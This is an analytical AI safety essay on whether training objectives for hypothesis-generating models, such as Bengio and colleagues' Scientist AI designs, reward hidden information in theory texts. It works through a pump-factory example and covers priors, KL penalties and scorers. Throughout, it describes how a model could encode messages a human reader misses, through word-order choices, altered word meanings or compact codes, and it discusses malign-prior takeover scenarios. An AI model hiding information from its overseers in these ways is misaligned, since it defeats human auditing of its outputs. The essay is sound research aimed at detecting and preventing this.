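# Do training objectives push hypothesis generators to hide information in their theories?

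## What a hypothesis generator is and how its theories could carry hidden information

A hypothesis generator is a model trained to produce candidate theories that explain given data, written in ordinary language or in a formal one such as equations or program code. Such models might propose explanations faster than scientists do. They also interest AI safety researchers, because people can read a theory in a way they can't read a neural network's weights. This readability helps only if the theory contains little information beyond what its reader finds in it. Whether training encourages or discourages hidden information depends on the training objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers.

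Suppose a factory has records of 1,000 pumps that give each pump's age, its room, the room's humidity and whether the pump failed within the year. A generator reads the records and writes "pumps fail more often in humid rooms". On another run it writes "old pumps fail more often", and on a third it writes something longer about seals. Each of these strings is a theory text. The text is distinct from its meaning, because many different strings could make the same claim about pumps, and most of the difficulty comes from this distinction.

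Three probabilities determine how well a theory does. The prior is the probability of the theory before anyone has seen the data, usually higher for simpler theories. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data actually observed, here the pattern of failures in the 1,000 records. The posterior is the probability of the theory once the data are in, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

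posterior(theory | data) ∝ prior(theory) × likelihood(data | theory)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express a theory in some chosen language. This is a form of Occam's razor. If two theories fit the records equally well, the shorter one has the higher posterior probability.

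We call whatever computes the likelihood the scorer. It may be a program that runs the theory, a language model that takes the theory as input and then predicts the records, or a person. The choice matters because a theory can leave numbers for the scorer to supply. For example, "Pumps fail more often in humid rooms" doesn't specify how much more often or how humid, so the scorer has to fill in both.

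### Why train a network to sample theories

The formula gives the posterior only up to a constant. To get an actual probability, we have to divide by the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible theory, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with wet grass. It is easy to estimate the probability of wet grass given rain, but much harder to estimate the probability of rain given wet grass, because that depends on every other way grass gets wet, such as sprinklers. Similarly, it is straightforward to calculate the expected number of pump failures from the theory that damp corrodes the bearings, but inferring a cause from the failures requires weighing all the rival causes.

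Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, moves through the space of theories step by step and visits the good ones more often. It can be slow, and it has trouble crossing from one cluster of good theories to another. The alternative, amortised inference, does the heavy computation once, to train a network that can then sample quickly from a distribution that is hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues favour the GFlowNet, a generator trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would sample theories from the posterior without anyone having to compute the sum over all theories.

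Sampling many theories, instead of keeping only the best one, helps avoid overconfidence when several theories fit the data. Suppose the factory's humid rooms also have the oldest pumps. Humidity and age then explain the failures about equally well, and a system that settles on one of them will be overconfident about how a new pump will fare in a humid room.

The method's proponents acknowledge that it may miss a good theory altogether, because the network is scored only on the theories it tries. They compare training to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, which gives the height of the places you visit but doesn't show you the other peaks. As of 2025, researchers had applied these methods only to short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

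Ordinary text generators learn from examples of the text they should produce. A generator trained on prior times likelihood does not need examples of good theories, because it learns from scores on texts it wrote itself. This matters for hidden information because imitation alone then does not keep the theories close to how people write.

### The two Scientist AI designs

The most developed proposals for such a generator are called Scientist AI, a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. The 2025 design has two parts. The hypothesis generator is a world model that samples theories from an approximate posterior. The theories consist of statements about causes and effects, in natural or formal language. The sec­ond part, an inference machine, answers questions. If a user asks how likely pump 417 is to fail next year, it should average the probability of failure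 under each theory, weighted by that theory's posterior probability. Computing this average exactly is infeasible, so the inference machine is also a neural network, trained partly on synthetic data from the world model. Bengio and colleagues add that in practice the likelihood of the data under each theory may have to come from the inference machine, in which case one network would write the theories and another would score them.

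That is the long-term plan. In the short term, the same paper proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and using it as a guardrail, a filter that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would do harm. Such a generator would start with the language model's existing habits and abilities.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parts differently. Its central part is a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims. A reading from a humidity sensor goes in as a fact, while a line in a technician's log goes in as "the technician wrote that the bearing had rusted", which is true whether or not the bearing had. A second part, the Explainer, proposes latent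 statements, which are claims that nobody observed directly and that would help to explain what people did observe. For the log entry, these must include "the bearing had rusted", and the Explainer may add others, such as "the seal let in moisture". The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probabilities, and it can average over several proposed sets of statements to improve its answer. Much of this exists as a list of requirements; for example, the paper gives no finished algorithm for relabelling the data.

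The Explainer is a smaller-scale hypothesis generator, since it writes a handful of statements per question, while the 2025 world model writes causal theories. In both designs, the text goes first to another network.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the objective reaches its optimum when the system finds explanations that predict the data well. The objective has no term for whether a person understands those explanations. The 2025 paper still predicts that the theories will be readable, because human scientists also look for theories that are short and make inference efficient. Its argument that the prior disfavours hidden agendas also relies on brevity. As an exception, the generator could in principle write out the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor, which the paper calls "a solution of last resort" because such a theory would be long.

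### Four things a theory text can contain

Some content is plain. For example, a reader who knows English can fully understand "Pumps fail more often in humid rooms" because the sentence means only what it appears to mean.

Some theories are dense but readable. The generator might write an equation for the odds of failure with terms for humidity, age and the product of the two. A maintenance engineer may need an afternoon and a statistics textbook to work out what it implies for the cellar, but they can understand all of it, and a colleague could check their interpretation.

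A theory could also contain content that only a model can decode, such as the parameters of a neural network printed as a long list of numbers, or a string of odd words that some scorer happens to turn into accurate predictions. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) calls such text "illegible but unconcealed". In one condition of its experiments, a model writes only a step-by-step computation, in a code based on the prefixes of words. An onlooker cannot follow the computation but can see at once that the text encodes something. In the full condition, the model has to embed the same kind of code in an ordinary answer to an ordinary request.

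A harder case is a familiar word with an altered meaning. "Humid" might come to mean, for the generator and its scorer, rooms on the north side of the building. The text would still look plain, but a person reading it would be wrong about what it does. The 2026 design paper considers a latent statement with a "divergent hidden meaning" and expects it to be penalised, because a word used oddly in one place fits badly with all the other evidence in which it occurs. Bengio was more tentative when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. His answer, recorded in Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, was drift in the meaning of the latent variables. He said that he had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the system's reading of a statement with that of a normal language model.

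The last kind of content is in the choice between equivalent wordings. "Pumps fail more often in humid rooms" and "in humid rooms, pumps fail more often" make the same claim. If a generator uses one order when pump 417 failed and the other when it did not, any model that has learned the convention can tell whether pump 417 failed from a sentence that never mentions it, even though the sentence is true and its words have their normal meanings. Formal languages also allow this kind of choice. Bengio and colleagues note that many different programs implement the same causal model, and that a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds cannot be distinguished from one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms.

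A generator's choice between alternative wordings carries a message only if the choice depends on something and some model can infer what it depends on from the wording. If the generator always puts the pumps first, the word order conveys nothing. Word order also conveys nothing about pumps if the generator picks it at random.

### What counts as hidden information

Hidden information is information that some model can recover from a theory's text but that a human who understands the text's plain meaning cannot. Examples include codes, words used with altered meanings, and messages carried by the choice of wording. Plainly stated content is not hidden, even when it is dense.

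Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, offer a way to make this precise. Their starting point is that information can be present in a text and still be of no use to a given reader, as with a French text and a reader who has only English. Let Y be the thing that a reader wants to get right, X what the reader already has, and Z the text. For a class V of readers, write U for the best expected result that any reader in the class can achieve, measured for instance as accuracy. The usable information in the text is the improvement that it brings:

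I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

They then compare a Receiver, who has the key to the code, with a Sentinel, who is about as capable but lacks the key. The steganographic gap is the usable information the Receiver gets minus the usable information the Sentinel gets. In the factory example, Y would be whether pump 417 failed. The theory text helps the model that knows the word-order convention guess Y but doesn't help the Sentinel, so the gap is positive.

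The definition of hidden information puts a person in the Sentinel's place. A person may get less out of an honest equation than a model does because the arithmetic is long, and a positive gap would then reflect effort rather than concealment. The definition therefore has to assume a person who has understood the text, with whatever time and tools that took. The gap also depends on the choice of Y. A theory text that gives away pump 417 may show no gap when the task is to predict next year's failure rate.

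Steganography is the narrower practice of placing a message in an innocent-looking text so that readers don't notice it is there. The word-order trick and the page of odd words both carry hidden information, but only the word-order trick is steganography. Usage in the literature varies. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as the same thing, whereas *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) includes a definition, written for a forecasting question, under which reusing words in a constructed language does not count as steganography. So even when a study finds no steganography in a model, the model's text may still carry a good deal of information that readers would miss.

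It also matters who decodes the message. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) distinguishes a message to another model from one that a model leaves for its own later steps. With a theory generator, the most likely recipient is the scorer or the inference machine, because these networks take the text as input and their output feeds back into training. The paper also treats separately the case where a model reasons internally and the particular words it writes make no difference. That case is also a problem for oversight, but it falls outside the definition because the text carries no message.

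Hidden information can mislead someone who relies on reading the theories in two ways. First, they may trust a theory's stated claim too much. The factory's engineer is told that the humidity theory scored very well, takes this as support for the claim about humidity, and orders dehumidifiers. If part of the score came from a code for which pumps had failed, the engineer trusted the claim more than the evidence justified. Second, they may miss something when they audit the theories. Bengio and colleagues count on people being able to inspect the Explainer's statements, and expect an explanation involving a scheming agent to show up there if the model can put it into words. But an inspector who reads only for the plain meaning won't check other information in the wording, which the downstream network may respond to. Neither problem requires the generator to intend to deceive, because a correlation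 between wording and score is enough to cause both.

### Three verdicts on a training objective

We can classify a training objective by comparing two theory texts with the same plain meaning, one of which also carries hidden information. The objective rewards hidden information if that text gets the higher training score, tolerates it if the scores are equal, and penalises it if that text scores lower. This classification describes the direction of the training pressure but does not predict what a particular network will do, since a network may fail to learn a code that would have raised its score. Even when an objective only tolerates hidden information, a code can appear by accident or persist because nothing stops it.

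The first step is to take the prior and the likelihood at face value and work out how much an extra bit of text lowers the prior and how much it can raise the likelihood. The second is to examine the scorer, because extra text can raise the likelihood only if whatever computes the likelihood can use it. Word order doesn't affect a program that runs an equation, for example, but it may affect a language model. The third is to examine the training rule. Reward maximisation favours the highest-scoring outputs and need not cover the others, so it can treat equivalent wordings differently from a rule that samples in proportion to the score. The fourth is to consider overseers, since some developers will add a monitor that deducts reward for content it flags, and this also changes the pressure on the generator. The last step is to test the trained generator, because the earlier steps all assume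 that the network does what its objective favours.

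## What an extra bit costs and earns under a posterior score

Suppose that a generator's reward is exactly prior times likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and puts both parts in the same unit, the bit:

score(theory) = log2 prior(theory) + log2 likelihood(data | theory)

One bit is a factor of two in probability. A theory with a prior of 1/1,024 has a log prior of −10 bits, and a theory that makes the data twice as probable as a rival does has one more bit of log likelihood.

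Now compare a theory T with a longer theory T′, which is T plus some addition. The addition could be a clause, a number or a string of symbols that nobody can read. Say that it lowers the log prior by k bits and raises the log likelihood by g bits. The sum over all possible theories is the same for T and T′, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by the other:

posterior(T′ | data) / posterior(T | data) = 2^(g − k)

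A perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore write T′ 2^(g − k) times as often as T. The addition raises the theory's score if g is larger than k. Whether a person can understand the addition doesn't affect the score, unless the prior depends on that.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Bengio and colleagues use this accounting in their 2025 paper to answer a worry that Paul Christiano raised in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This prior covers every computer program that could have produced the data, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and in some of those universes intelligent beings with goals would evolve. The beings might work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make decisions. They could then try to control whichever part of their universe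 the program outputs, and make it match what that person had observed so far. The program would predict well and gain weight until the person faced a decision the beings cared about, and then the beings would change the output to suit themselves.

A hypothesis can fit the data and still contain an agent with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely in their system. Their world model is a collection of causal variables, each with few direct causes, and including an agent would add bits to those causal mechanisms. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide the prior by 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agent would need many more than ten. The network that turns theories into predictions also has limited computation, so using some of it to plan a long-term takeover would make other predictions worse and lower the likelihood. They call the reductions in prior and likelihood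 a "double penalty", though they add that the threat needs more research.

In terms of the formula, they claim that k is at least 10 and that g is negative. Mark Xu, who restates Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, discusses an objection close to the first claim: a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign has to be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu answers that the program doesn't need to contain the malign part. It only specifies some physics and a place to read the output, and the beings inside come up with the strategy themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe, while any program that accounts for the circumstances of an important decision would take at least a million bytes. On this view, the dangerous hypothesis is a different theory rather than an honest one with ten bits added, and if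 it is the shorter of the two, k is negative.

This scenario probably does not carry over to a hypothesis generator. The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, and a later blog post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that nobody who needed answers would use such a prior. A practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe before it predicts anything is very slow. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed a prior based on the fastest way of computing the data, because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. One reply to the post was that real prediction algorithms don't use their computation optimally, which leaves room for a hypothesis with a more efficient predictor inside it. The dispute is still open, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign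 prior argument* gives the malign prior argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

In the Scientist AI design, the limit on computation works much like a preference for fast programs. If a theory takes too much computation to work through, the inference machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood of the data under it, so a theory that required simulating a civilisation would score very badly. But Xu's answer includes a smaller point that doesn't depend on simulated universes. Unwanted content can be part of what makes a theory predict well, and the ten-bit argument doesn't cover that case.

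### Additions that improve the fit

If an addition explains nothing, g is zero and the odds against it are 2^k to 1, however much data there are. Here the ten-bit argument holds. (It holds for each particular addition. There are 1,024 different ways to fill ten bits, so theories with some idle ten-bit string attached could together weigh about as much as the theory without one. But nearly all of those strings would be noise, which tells no model anything.)

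An addition that improves the fit can raise the posterior score if there are enough records. The pump factory figures here and below are our own illustrations, not measurements. Suppose an addition to the humidity theory lowers the log prior by 12 bits and raises the log likelihood by 0.02 bits per record, which makes each recorded outcome about 1.4% more probable on average. With 100 records, the likelihood gain is 2 bits, so g − k is −10 and the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the addition. With 1,000 records, the gain is 20 bits, so g − k is 8 and the odds are 256 to 1 in its favour. The break-even point is 600 records.

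The prior penalizes extra bits once, while the gain from them grows with every record. With a billion records, the same 12 bits would raise the score if they gained more than 0.000000012 bits per record. So the prior protects less against any fixed number of extra bits as the data set grows, and a system meant to explain most of what people have observed would have a very large data set.

This also affects the "last resort" theory, a machine-learning predictor written out parameter by parameter. Bengio and colleagues expect the generator to prefer a more compact theory that explains the data equally well, and it should, but such a theory may not exist. A small network with 1,000 parameters at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits to write out. If it predicts the data better than the best readable theory by 0.05 bits per record, and we ignore the readable theory's own length, the network scores higher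 once there are more than 320,000 records.

Bengio and colleagues have some reason to hope that compact theories exist. They point out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large neural network, and that the laws of physics are short, although their consequences are very hard to compute. It is less clear that pump failures in a particular factory follow such short laws.

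Competition for computation counts against an agent that spends effort on something other than prediction. It doesn't count in the same way against a code that helps with prediction, because decoding the code is part of making the prediction. It may even favour such a code. Bengio and colleagues observe that the equations of quantum physics are useless for predicting a large molecule if the inference machine can't carry out the calculation, so the posterior would come to favour the approximations of chemistry. Those approximations reduce the computation needed, but so would a table of fitted coefficients, and a limit on computation doesn't distinguish shortcuts that people can read from ones they can't.

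In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior itself can be mistaken if the prior is bad, and they rest the case for safety on other grounds. They argue that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with, and that training gives no direct signal in their favour because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. That argument may work against hidden goals, but it can't simply be carried over to hidden information, because the likelihood gives a direct signal in favour of an obscure addition that improves the fit.

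### What kind of information can pay for itself

A message about the data can still lower a posterior score. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pumps failed, and that the plain theory gives every pump a 10% chance of failure. The generator could add a code that names one failed pump, which takes about 10 bits. The scorer can then raise the probability of that pump's failure from 10% to nearly 100%, a gain of about 3.3 bits. Overall, adding the code lowers the score by almost 7 bits.

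Listing all the failures at once is more efficient, but the best possible code for the list still takes about 470 bits and gains about 470 bits, so the generator is no better off. There is a general reason for this. Suppose the plain theory is true, so there is no pattern left to find, and the weights 2^(−k) of all the possible additions sum to at most 1, as in a proper prior. Each addition assigns its own probabilities to the data, so its average value of 2^g is 1. The average of 2^(g − k), summed over all the additions, is then at most 1, so the chance of any addition beating the plain theory by 1,024 to 1 is at most 1 in 1,024.

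An addition that raises the score by a wide margin has therefore almost certainly caught a real regularity, such as pumps fitted before 2015 failing twice as often. This limits what a generator could hide, but it restricts only the content and leaves the wording free. The limit also depends on the scorer not having learned the records beforehand, since a scorer that had could turn a very short tag into a long list of memorised failures.

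### Weighting the likelihood more heavily

The result depends on weighting the prior and the likelihood equally, which common training methods don't always do. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient β.

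Suppose the reward is the log likelihood of the data, and the original model's distribution over texts serves as the prior. Training then tries to maximise

average of log2 likelihood(data | theory) − β × KL(generator ‖ prior)

Dividing by β doesn't change where the maximum is. The expression that results is a constant minus the KL divergence between the generator and a distribution proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/β). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible generator is

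generator(theory) ∝ prior(theory) × likelihood(data | theory)^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A smaller β weakens the penalty, and the odds for an addition become 2^(g/β − k). If β is 0.1, the generator treats each of the 100 records as if it had occurred ten times. The addition that gained 2 bits now counts as gaining 20, and the odds change from 1,024 to 1 against it to 256 to 1 in favour.

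But repeating the old records doesn't test a false pattern the way real additional data would, because new data would include new pumps, on which the pattern would tend to fail. The code that names one failed pump takes 10 bits and improves the fit by 3.3 bits, which count as 33 when β = 0.1. The list of all 100 failures takes about 470 bits, and its improvement now counts as about 4,700. A weak KL penalty therefore rewards memorising individual records, which the ordinary posterior does not.

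Some developers may reward the average log likelihood per record instead of the total. The number of records then drops out of the formula, and 1/β takes its place. The 12-bit addition, which improves the log likelihood by 0.02 bits per record, raises the score if 1/β is more than 600, however many pumps the factory has.

Raising the whole score, prior included, to the power 1/β changes the odds in favour of an addition to 2^((g − k)/β). This is called changing the temperature, and Bengio and colleagues mention it as one of the methods that can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. The sign of g − k stays the same, so an addition that was disfavoured before is still disfavoured, and more strongly if β is below 1. With β = 0.1, odds of 2^10 against the addition become 2^100 against it. Whether a low temperature lowers the gain needed to justify an extra bit therefore depends on whether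 it applies to the prior as well.

### How the choice of prior sets the price

So far k has been a given number, but in practice it depends on how the prior measures simplicity. Bengio and colleagues leave open which language the theories should be written in, a problem philosophers have long complained about. Pruss (2026) notes that priors based on description length are attractive for science because they favour regularities. For example, "all ravens are black" is much shorter than a list of ravens and their colours. He thinks the big problem is the choice of language. The ideal language would follow the real divisions in nature, but we don't know it, and without it the choice is arbitrary.

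Xu illustrates the effect of an awkward language with a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside a quotation has to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add the one command that executes a quotation as code. Programs written this way lose any safety property that the awkward language had and ordinary Python lacks.

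A theory language can create the same kind of detour. Suppose the generator could add either the 60-character clause "and pumps fitted before 2015 fail twice as often as new ones" or the four-character code "q7Zx". Suppose also that the scorer responds identically to both, so either addition gains 0.02 bits per record. Now compare two priors. The first assigns 6 bits to every character, the number needed to pick one symbol out of 64. The second assigns bits according to how improbable the text is under a language model, say 60 bits for the code and 40 for the clause.

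| | 6 bits per character | Language-model prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the code | 24 bits | 60 bits |
| Cost of the clause | 360 bits | 40 bits |
| Records before the code pays | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Records before the clause pays | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Odds between the two | 2^336 to 1 for the code | 2^20 to 1 for the clause |

With between 1,200 and 18,000 records, the code is worth adding under the character count, but the readable clause is not. The language-model prior instead favours the clause over the code by about a million to one.

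The code and the clause make identical predictions, so the odds between them depend only on the prior, however many pumps the factory examines. The common reassurance that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate therefore doesn't apply here. Translating a theory from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits (although, as Xu says, the number can be large), and enough evidence will outweigh any fixed number, but only when the theories make different predictions.

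A language-model prior is clearly better than a character count for getting readable theories. But it measures how familiar a text is, which is only loosely related to whether a reader can understand it. It may heavily penalize an unusual equation that any engineer could follow, and it barely penalizes a fluent sentence that serves as a code. Neither prior penalizes giving a familiar word a new meaning. If the scorer takes "humid" to mean "on the north side", the text has the same characters and the same probability under a language model. If that reading fits the records better, the theory's likelihood goes up while its prior stays the same. Here k is zero, so any gain in likelihood raises the posterior score.

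The comparison with human science that Bengio and colleagues rely on is therefore incomplete. Scientists also have to explain their theories to each other, and a simplicity prior based on text length leaves that requirement out. Such a prior favours a readable version of a claim over a coded one only when the readable version is shorter.

### Rewarding likelihood alone

Some developers might leave out the prior and reward only how well a theory predicts the data. Then k disappears, and an addition raises the reward whenever g is greater than zero. The code that names one failed pump, which lowered the posterior score by almost 7 bits, now raises the reward, and so does the code for the next one. The highest possible reward goes to a text that specifies the outcome for every pump, since a scorer that can read it will give the records a probability of 1. A plain list of pump numbers would earn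 this reward, and so would a page of gibberish that the scorer could read, because the objective rewards the extra information equally in either form.

Bengio and colleagues recommend spreading confidence over several equally good theories to remedy overconfidence. That would not solve this problem, which comes from the lack of a penalty for length.

Developers would probably set a maximum length, if only to save computation. A limit is a crude prior that applies no penalty to text up to the limit and rules out anything longer. With a limit of 200 characters, the generator can fit in three of the 60-character clauses or fifty of the four-character codes. If each clause and each code is worth the same number of bits, the codes add more than sixteen times as much to the score. So a length limit with no other prior rewards whatever packs the most predictive information into each character, and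 ordinary English is not very dense. A generator that started out as a language model would write ordinary sentences at first, and it might never find a code that its scorer could use. If it did, nothing in the objective would push it back towards English.

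## How the method of computing the likelihood decides what can be hidden

So far we have assumed a value for g, the number of bits that an addition contributes to the log likelihood. In practice the scorer determines g. To compare scorers, we can keep a theory's claim fixed and check whether changing only its wording ever raises the likelihood.

### Programs

Suppose the pump theory is a short Python function that takes a pump's age and its room's humidity and returns a probability of failure. The scorer runs the function on all 1,000 records and adds up the log probabilities of what happened. Renaming a variable, swapping two independent lines or adding a comment doesn't change the probabilities the function returns, so these edits can't raise the likelihood. The objective doesn't penalise a message hidden in the order of the lines, but it does penalise one in a comment if the prior counts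 characters.

Extra bits raise the likelihood only if the calculation uses them, so they must be in constants or special cases. A special case such as "if the pump number is 417, return 0.99" is easy to spot. Constants are harder to check because humidity thresholds of 71% and 71.38264% mean nearly the same thing to an engineer, even though the extra digits may be there to put a few particular pumps on the correct side of the threshold.

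In the extreme case, a single constant can encode all the outcomes. In our own example, the rule is "pump n failed if sin(2ⁿπw) is negative", where w is a number between 0 and 1. The sine is negative when the nth binary digit of w is 1, so the right w reproduces all 1,000 outcomes, and the rule looks like a law about an oscillation. But w takes 1,000 bits to write down, and predicting every outcome perfectly gains only about 470 bits over the plain theory, so the rule scores lower than the plain theory under the ordinary posterior. It would score higher under a weak KL penalty that counts the gain ten times.

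Someone who understands the function and has a computer can find everything in it, so strictly speaking none of this information is hidden. Misleading names are a bigger risk for a hurried reader. The function could compute a variable called "humid" from the room number, and it would run just as well. Nothing in the likelihood prevents this, but anyone who checks the code can see how the variable is defined, whereas a theory in English usually doesn't include such definitions.

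People defined what each Python command does. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Theorizer, a system that learns the commands too. Its training data are pairs of observations, one before some change and one after. One network picks an operation from a learned list, a second network (the executor) applies it to an internal representation of the scene, and the two repeat this until the result matches the second observation. The sequence of operations is the theory. To keep theories short, training multiplies the error after k steps by λᵏ, where λ > 1, and keeps the length with the smallest product. An extra step therefore lowers the product only if it divides the error by more than λ.

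The operations are "abstract symbols without predefined semantics", and they get their meaning from what the executor does with them. These theories run like programs, but a person can't read them like Python and has to watch what each symbol does. The network that picks the operations also takes the second observation as an input, so it could use the symbols to encode that particular observation instead of the rule behind it. Five symbols from a list of 16 (our own example figures) could distinguish about a million cases.

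In the system's main test, Baek and colleagues infer a program from one pair of observations, run it on a different starting observation that underwent the same change, and measure the error. A code for the details of the first pair would be useless for the second. They report that the inferred programs transfer, which is good evidence that the symbols stand for reusable operations, though it may still be impossible to put those operations into words. They also found that the system could learn shortcuts when its intermediate states did not have to correspond to valid observations, so they added a loss that pulls those states back towards valid ones.

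### A frozen language model

A theory in English has no interpreter to run it, so the obvious substitute is a language model that predicts the records with the theory in its prompt. We call the model frozen if its weights stay the same while the generator learns.

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about a text game in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed baby herbivores. One language model proposes a set of hypotheses in English. Another, a frozen model called the Statistician, takes the hypotheses, the current state of the game and an action, and assigns a probability to the state that followed. The score is the sum of the log probabilities over 150 such transitions. A new set replaces the current one if it scores higher, and sometimes if it scores lower, with a probability that shrinks as the gap grows. When hand-designed policies collected the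 data, the Statistician predicted every type of transition better with hypotheses than without.

The stated goal is to find the smallest set of hypotheses that maximises the probability the Statistician assigns to what happens in the game. A false hypothesis can serve this goal as well as a true one if it improves the predictions. The search assumes a uniform prior, so the rule for accepting a new set rewards only likelihood and doesn't penalise length.

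A hypothesis can raise the likelihood through its wording alone, without describing how the game works. The next state is a sentence, and the score covers every word of it. A hypothesis that repeats the game's stock phrases could therefore make those sentences more probable even if it doesn't explain how plants grow. In the factory, a theory that contains the string "status: FAILED" might help a language model predict the format of the records. This effect is fairly harmless, and a developer can remove most of it by comparing only the probabilities of "failed" and "did not fail".

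Associations between words are harder to remove. Suppose the records list which side of the building each room is on. The word "mossy" in a theory about humidity might raise the model's estimate of failures on the north side, because "moss" and "north" often appear together in text. If the north-side pumps do fail more often, the objective rewards including the word, even though an engineer would probably take it as decoration.

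A frozen scorer does limit codes in one way, because the generator has to find wordings that the scorer already responds to usefully. No existing model has learned that putting "in humid rooms" first means that pump 417 survived, so that convention wouldn't raise the score. WorldLLM limits the search further. Levy and colleagues did not train the model that writes the hypotheses, and each run tried only about 2,000 candidates (five in each of 400 rounds), all in the ordinary English of an off-the-shelf model. They describe the resulting theories as human-interpretable, as we'd expect from such a small search. A generator trained on the same score over millions of texts would have many more chances to find phrases that raise the score but mean little to a person.

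### A person

Most of these problems would go away if a person did the scoring, because a person's predictions don't improve when a theory contains something the person can't understand. The best-known scheme of this kind is Paul Christiano's "learning the prior", which *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos all the huskies are on snow. In the new, unlabelled photos some are on grass. A neural network might learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half, which fits the labelled photos perfectly. The scheme avoids this as follows:

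1. The search runs over texts z, each a set of instructions for labelling, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible each z is in itself, and how probable a label is given a photo and z. Since they can't judge every candidate, two models learn to predict their judgements.
3. The search keeps the text z* with the highest value of log prior(z) + Σ log likelihood(label | photo, z).
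4. People use z* to label a sample of the new photos.
5. A final model learns to imitate those labels and does the rest.

The sum in step 3 is the posterior score from the previous section, with people's probabilities used for both the prior and the likelihood. The white-pixel rule has the same likelihood as the sensible rule on the labelled photos, but people find it much less plausible, so its lower prior gives it a lower score.

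If the search adds "q7Zx" to the instructions, the labellers make the same predictions but think less of the instructions. Human labellers therefore penalise additions for being unreadable, which neither a program nor a frozen language model does. The word-order code doesn't raise the score either. Persuasive phrasing might still raise a person's estimates, but that is a different problem from hidden information.

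In practice the search maximises the output of the two models that imitate people. A text could score well because the models wrongly predict that people would approve of it. To correct such errors, the scheme keeps collecting human judgements on the texts the search currently favours and retrains the models on them. This should help as long as people can judge those texts.

People may not be able to read a theory that captures everything a strong network has learned, because it could be enormous. The post says natural language may not be able to convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently, and gives protein folding as an example of something people would struggle to follow. It suggests amplification or debate, in which AI systems help a person judge material that is too large to read. But the person then relies on a model to read the text, so how that model responds to wording matters again.

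The prior is harder to judge than the likelihood. To predict whether pump 417 will fail, a person may need only one page of a long theory, but the prior depends on the whole theory. Checking it in small pieces isn't enough. Suppose that each failure has exactly one of four equally likely causes: damp, age, load or a manufacturing fault. Consider three claims about one failure, "damp or age", "damp or load" and "age or load". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true at once. If the last claim is replaced with "damp", every pair still has probability 1/4, but all three are now true together with probability 1/4. Someone who checks only two claims at a time therefore can't tell a possible theory from an impossible one. Any claim in a part of the theory that nobody examines also has no effect on the prior the theory is given.

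The post also considers making z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. This is easier to search for than a very long text, but it brings back the problem of altered meanings. A network whose snow-detecting circuit is labelled "husky detector" would fit the labelled photos just as well. The hope is that people who see the "husky detector" responding to snow, and not to ears or fur, will find this implausible and rate it lower. It is an open question whether notes could ever explain a large network well enough for that, and the post describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

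### A reader that earns reward by recovering information

Other designs reward a text according to how well a second network can recover something from it. This is closer to a likelihood than it may seem. If the reader's guess is ĥ, the true value is h, and we model the errors as Gaussian with variance σ², then

log likelihood(h | text) = constant − ‖h − ĥ‖² / 2σ²

Training a writer to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction is therefore the same as training it to raise a likelihood. But there is more to recover than in the pump records, which contain one yes or no per pump. A photograph or a network's internal state contains far more detail than any readable description of it.

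Researchers have considered such a reward for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out and not just what a person would believe. In the usual example, a predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a room with a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the camera. A second network, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's activations (its internal numbers as it runs). Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a popular proposal to give the reporter's answers to an auxiliary model, most often one that tries to guess the activations, and to reward the reporter when the answers help. The reasoning is that true answers about the diamond should be useful to the auxiliary model.

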